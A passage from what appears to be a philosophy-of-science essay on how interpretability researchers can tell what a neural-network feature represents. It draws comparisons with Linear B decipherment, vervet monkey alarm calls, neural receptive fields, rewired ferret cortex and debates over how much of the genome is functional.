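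The fallacy does not refute the constitutive claim, because few defenders of the claim say that a feature's first appearance fixes its content. Godfrey-Smith's theory, for instance, is based on the recent past. Recent use is also much better evidence of what "magazine" means than the word's origin in an Arabic word for storehouses.

### A network's record and a philologist's

When developers publish a network's training data and checkpoints, researchers have a far better record than any philologist. The surviving Linear B tablets are a small, accidental sample of what the clerks wrote, and philologists can't request more examples of a rare sign. Researchers can write as many new passages as they like to test a feature. They can also look up what the network was trained on before a given checkpoint, and no one has a comparable record for a child or a Bronze Age clerk. Finally, they can retrain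 the network with one thing changed, while a historian can't find out what "magazine" would mean today if the periodical of 1731 had been given another title.

Researchers interpreting a neural network are worse off than decipherers in other respects. Decipherers of Linear B could aim for a single correct list of signs, because the clerks had to tell the signs apart to read each other's tablets. Two sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features, and researchers have no community of readers whose practice would show which division is right. They can avoid this problem by using neurons as the units, but a neuron need not correspond to one unit of meaning.

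No one can tell researchers what a feature means or point out when it is wrong. The clerks who wrote Linear B died more than 3,000 years ago, but even they left some evidence of their mistakes. On one tablet a clerk began a name with sign 38 and then changed it to sign 28, and the erased sign is still visible in the clay. Ventris could treat the first version as an error because the clerk had corrected it. Training corrects a network too, and researchers can recover every correction from the checkpoints if developers saved enough of them. But in ordinary language-model training, the loss measures the error in the predicted token, and a feature can correctly identify a lie even when that prediction is wrong.

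## How biologists establish what signals, neurons and genes are for

Biologists study systems that nobody designed and that cannot answer questions. In this respect, their work resembles interpretability research more than linguistics does. They have argued for decades about how to tell what an animal's call, a neuron or a stretch of DNA is for, and how much the answer depends on the past.

### Four questions about one trait

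In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, separated four questions that biologists can ask about any trait. Nesse (2018) illustrates them with fever in *Tinbergen's four questions*, and we can also ask them about the "deception" feature.

| Question | Fever | The "deception" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the body detects an infection and raises its temperature | What makes the feature fire and what it affects |
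| Development | How this control system forms in each person | How the feature formed from checkpoint to checkpoint |
| Function | How fever affects survival and reproduction | How its firings affected the loss |
| Evolution | How the system arose and changed over generations | No clear equivalent |

A full answer to one question can leave the others open. Someone who knew exactly how the body raises its temperature might still not know whether fever helps people survive an infection or is part of the damage, and a doctor needs to know this when deciding whether to bring a fever down. Knowing a trait's origin doesn't settle its function either. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* points out that a behaviour's original function may differ from its present one.

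According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, many apparent disagreements disappear once people notice that they are answering different questions. But Millikan and Neander could agree on the answers to all four of Tinbergen's questions and still disagree, because none of those questions is about what a state represents.

How a feature formed and what it is for are also harder to separate in a network. An animal develops within one lifetime, while selection acts over many generations. In a network, both processes happen in a single training run, because the adjustments that build a feature also preserve it if it is useful. Researchers can therefore easily slip from "this feature formed when jokes appeared in the data" to "this feature is for detecting jokes".

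### What vervet monkeys' alarm calls are about

In the 1960s Thomas Struhsaker reported that vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond differently to each. But a monkey that runs up a tree after a leopard call may be responding to the sight of the leopard rather than to the call. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) recounts how Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested in 1980 whether the calls alone were enough. In 88 trials, they played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker near wild vervets when no predator was present, and filmed the monkeys for 10 seconds before and after each call. The table gives the results for monkeys on the ground. A trial counts toward a response if at least one monkey showed that response for longer after the call than before it.

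| Call | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

These are tendencies rather than fixed reactions, but they suit how the predators hunt. The differences remained when Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler used long and short versions of each call and, in some trials, made all the calls equally loud. This suggests that the calls don't express only how frightened the caller is. The eagle call also doesn't seem to be a simple instruction to hide in a bush or climb a tree. When monkeys were already in a tree, it made at least one of them run out in 5 of 17 trials, while no leopard or snake call did.

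Young monkeys use the calls more loosely. Infants gave eagle calls to many kinds of bird, including pigeons, and even to falling leaves. Juveniles were more selective, and adults gave them almost only to martial eagles, the most dangerous bird of prey. But even infants gave leopard calls mainly to mammals on the ground and snake calls to snakes and other long, thin things, so their calls were not random.

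An infant monkey that calls at a leaf has made a mistake if the call represents an eagle, but not if it represents anything in the air. The record of the infant's development fits both readings. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the call represents an eagle from the start because of how it benefited earlier monkeys. If those theories are right, the call's meaning depends on events before the infant was born, and someone who looked only at the infant's first calls would choose too broad a meaning.

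Fischer thinks the link between something overhead and the eagle call is largely innate. Infant vervets give the call at leaves, which they can't have learned from adults because adults don't do it. Her team also flew a drone over green monkeys, a West African species that diverged from vervets about 2.1 million years ago. Although the drone was new to them, they responded with calls very similar to the vervets' eagle calls.

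### The dispute over functional reference

In the early 1990s biologists introduced the term "functional reference" for calls that meet two conditions. Animals give the call only for a particular kind of thing, and listeners that hear only the call respond as they would to the thing itself. The term applies whether or not the caller intends to inform anyone. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) were similarly cautious when they described such communication as "functionally semantic".

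Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, tested the first condition on the original recordings in *Vervets revisited* (2015). A statistical procedure that used only the sound of a call assigned 98.7% of females' alarm calls to the right predator. When the researchers added similar-sounding calls from fights, the figure fell to 71.4%. Part of the fall has little to do with predators, because the procedure now had five situations to choose from instead of three and often confused fights within a group with fights between groups. It still identified 94.5% of the calls for leopards and other ground predators, 90.9% of those for snakes and 81.6% of those for eagles. But females also gave one type of snake call during fights between groups, and Price and colleagues conclude that only the leopard call clearly meets the first condition.

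The second condition proved too easy to meet. After the drone flights, Fischer's team played green monkeys a recording of the drone, and the monkeys scanned the sky. They had learned to associate the sound with the drone, but the sound doesn't refer to a drone the way a word does. Fischer compares primate calls to smoke, which indicates a fire without being a symbol for it. In 2012 she and Brandon Wheeler wrote that the concept of functional reference had "outlived its usefulness".

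Context also affects how listeners respond to a call. Female green monkeys give similar chirps for leopards and snakes. *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw a model leopard or snake before hearing a chirp, and Fischer reports that they took this context into account. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* goes further, arguing that the one-to-one links between calls and predators mostly no longer hold.

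One reply is that a call can be informative without being exclusive. Price and colleagues accept that vervet calls barely resemble words, but argue that the differences between calls, perhaps together with the context, are enough for listeners to choose a suitable response. There is also some evidence that certain calls bring particular things to mind. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* found that alarm calls evoked representations of objects as well as emotions, though it tested only one bonobo.

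The two conditions correspond to a feature's firing profile and its effects, and the criticisms apply to features too. A "deception" feature can look highly specific if researchers tested it on lies and honest reports but not on jokes. Later layers that respond to the feature as they would to a lie may have learned only what its activity correlates with.

### Mapping what a neuron responds to

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene, and the pattern within it, that changes how often the neuron fires. To map one, researchers record from the neuron while an animal views spots, bars or random patterns, and compare its responses. A common calculation averages the images, giving more weight to those that produced more firing. If xᵢ is the brightness of one patch in image i and nᵢ is the number of times the neuron fired, the value for that patch is

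Σ nᵢxᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Suppose the images contain only a left and a right patch, each either white (+1) or black (−1). A neuron fires six times when the left patch is white and the right is black, and twice for each of the other three combinations. The left patch then scores (6 + 2 − 2 − 2)/12, or 0.33, and the right patch scores −0.33. The map shows that the neuron responds most strongly to an edge with light on the left and dark on the right.

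The map does not show what the neuron represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that such a neuron could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture, because it carries information about all three.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, list four things that an experiment can establish about a neural response r and a property s of the world. The response may be *sensitive* to s, *specific* to s, *invariant* to other properties such as lighting, and *functional*, meaning that later processing uses it. The first two can be measured as

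sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

where H is uncertainty and I is shared information, both in bits. Suppose a neuron has eight equally common firing rates, four that occur only when a face is in view and four that occur only when there is none. Its firing settles whether there is a face, so its sensitivity is 1. But H(r) is 3 bits and only 1 of them concerns faces, so its specificity is 1/3. The label "face neuron" would leave out two-thirds of the variation in its activity.

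These measures depend on what the researchers vary. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a neuron that responds to colour will seem sensitive to ripeness, so Pohl and colleagues recommend including ripe apples that are green.

### Correlation, cause and purpose

Information alone does not explain error. Baker, Lange and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left of an object that is really on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object as it did without the glasses, yet it seems to misrepresent the object's location.

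Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish three things that neuroscientists may mean by "representation", each building on the one before. Penn Today's *Defining neural representation* explains them with the example of a mouse. Some of the mouse's neurons fire when it sees a predator (correlation), their activity makes it run away (causal role), and the activity exists so that the mouse will survive (purpose).

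The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds to faces. Electrical stimulation of it makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs their ability to recognise faces. These findings establish both correlation and cause, but they do not settle whether a response to an electrical outlet that looks like a face would be an error, because that depends on the region's purpose.

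Neuroscientists usually assume a purpose instead of establishing one. In an earlier version of their paper, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), Baker, Lansdell and Kording say that this assumption is fairly safe for a worm following a chemical gradient, because its evolutionary past and its present goals both point to survival. Researchers have variously proposed that the primary visual cortex serves to save energy, recognise objects or represent certainty. Baker and colleagues accept theories that base purpose on either past selection or present goals, but they insist that researchers can claim a state represents something only if they can say when it misrepresents.

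### Ferrets with rerouted vision

Neuroscientists can also change an animal's development and observe what its neurons come to do. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes such an experiment in newborn ferrets. Surgeons damaged a midbrain area that normally receives fibres from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry signals about sound to a relay deep in the brain. Fibres from the eyes then grew into this relay, which sends signals to the auditory cortex.

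*Against cortical reorganisation* describes an experiment in which researchers trained such ferrets to respond differently to sights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, the animals depended mainly on the rerouted path but could still identify a stimulus as visual. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

The ferrets' auditory cortex could therefore be used for different things depending on the input it received as they grew up. Evolution had shaped this region for hearing, so if evolved function alone determined content, its activity would represent sounds and every response to light would be an error. It is more natural to say that the region acquired a new function, which is possible if functions can arise through learning as well as evolution, as Landau and Keren hold.

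The result is weaker evidence of a change in how the region works. Earlier research suggested that the rewired cortex came to distinguish the orientation of lines, as visual cortex does, but in this experiment the ferrets only had to detect that something was visible. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that the auditory cortex may have applied its usual processing to unusual input. The ferrets also do not support the constitutive claim, because their brains, like Mutlu's paired networks, differ in the present as well as in the past.

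### How much of the genome has a function

DNA is the clearest case in which two ideas of function give different answers. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large effort to map activity across the human genome, reported that 80.4% of the genome was functional (discussed in *On causal roles and selected effects*). The project counted a region as functional if cells copied it into RNA, certain regulatory proteins attached to it, or its packaging showed particular chemical or structural features (*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*).

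Evolutionary biologists estimate the functional share by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but natural selection tends to remove those that damage something useful. A useful stretch therefore changes more slowly than one where mutations do no harm. If O is the number of differences between two species in a stretch of DNA and E is the number expected without selection, then the share of changes that selection removed is roughly

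1 − O/E

If there are 6 differences where 30 would be expected, this is 0.8. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* reports that such comparisons put 3–15% of the human genome under this kind of selection. Methods that account for fast-changing sequences that still matter tend to give the higher figures.

ENCODE's figure describes causal role, in a very loose sense, while the lower figure describes etiological function. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, say that every structure in the genome has effects but only some have functions. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's reasoning to saying that a car's hood has the function of harming pedestrians. *On causal roles and selected effects* objects that although ENCODE chose kinds of activity typical of genes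 with known functions, this doesn't mean that all DNA with such activity has a function.

The dispute is also about how selection is measured. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argue that the lower estimates are partly circular. To calculate E, biologists need DNA that is free of selection, and they often use the remains of transposons, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. If some of these remains are useful, E is too low. If its true value were 40 rather than 30, for example, a stretch with 30 differences, which had seemed free of selection, would score 0.25. Mattick and Dinger also argue that regulatory DNA can change more freely than protein-coding DNA and still work.

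Their opponents point out that the lungfish genome is 60 times the size of ours, and it is hard to believe that a lungfish needs so much more DNA than a person. Mattick and Dinger reply that many of the largest genomes are that large because they contain extra full sets of chromosomes and large amounts of repeated DNA, whose importance is unknown. Their explanation shows that genome size is a poor guide to complexity, but not that most human DNA is useful.

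A count of every feature that fires in a recognisable pattern would resemble ENCODE's count of active DNA. It could include features that training didn't keep, since Heap and colleagues found easily labelled features even in networks with random weights. Evolutionary comparisons are a better model for identifying features that training kept because they were useful. But even a perfect score from such a comparison would show only that a stretch of DNA has some function, and biologists need other experiments to find out what that function is.

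### The methods side by side

| Method | Evidence | Outside anchor | Use of the past | Test for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciphering Linear B | Patterns of signs | Pictures, place names and later Greek | As evidence | Corrections and departures from usual spelling |
| Interviewing speakers | Uses that speakers accept or reject | Situations the linguist presents | Little | Speakers' corrections |
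| Learning words across scenes | What is present when a word occurs | Objects in view | The learner's earlier scenes | A guess that fails in a later scene |
| Tracing a word through documents | Dated uses | Things and events that writers describe | As the main evidence | Departures from established use |
| Playing alarm calls | When animals call and how listeners respond | Predators | Benefits to ancestors, mostly inferred | Calls without a predator |
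| Mapping and altering neurons | Firing, and effects of stimulation or damage | Stimuli and behaviour | Purpose usually assumed | Behaviour that fails |
| Comparing genomes | Differences between species | Survival and reproduction | Past selection is what it measures | Harmful mutations |
| Testing a finished network | Firing profiles and interventions | Inputs and correct outputs | None | Wrong outputs, if researchers can trace them to the feature |
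| Tracing a feature's training | Checkpoints, influence scores and retraining | Training data and the loss | A detailed record, if developers kept one | Firings that raised the loss, with the same difficulty |

Each comparison with networks fails in some respect. Unlike scripts, words and names, features have no community of users whose practice and shared assumptions narrow the possible interpretations.

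The nearest equivalent to playing a recorded alarm call is to activate a feature when its usual cause is absent. The network's response is harder to interpret than an animal's, however. It is easy to see why climbing a tree helps against a leopard, but the later layers of a network respond with more activations, which researchers must also interpret.

Interpretability researchers can record and alter every unit in a network, which neuroscientists cannot do in a ferret or a person. But neuroscientists know much more about what their subjects need. A mouse has to escape predators, for example, whereas a language model in pre-training is trained only to predict tokens, and that goal is compatible with many accounts of what a feature is for.

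Comparing genomes works because species descend from a common ancestor and then accumulate mutations separately. Networks trained from different random weights have no common ancestor. A feature that forms in all of them is like wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats. Its repeated appearance suggests that the feature is useful but does not show that training would preserve it against random changes. To test that, researchers could make many copies of one checkpoint, slightly alter the weights of each at random, continue training, and see which features recover.
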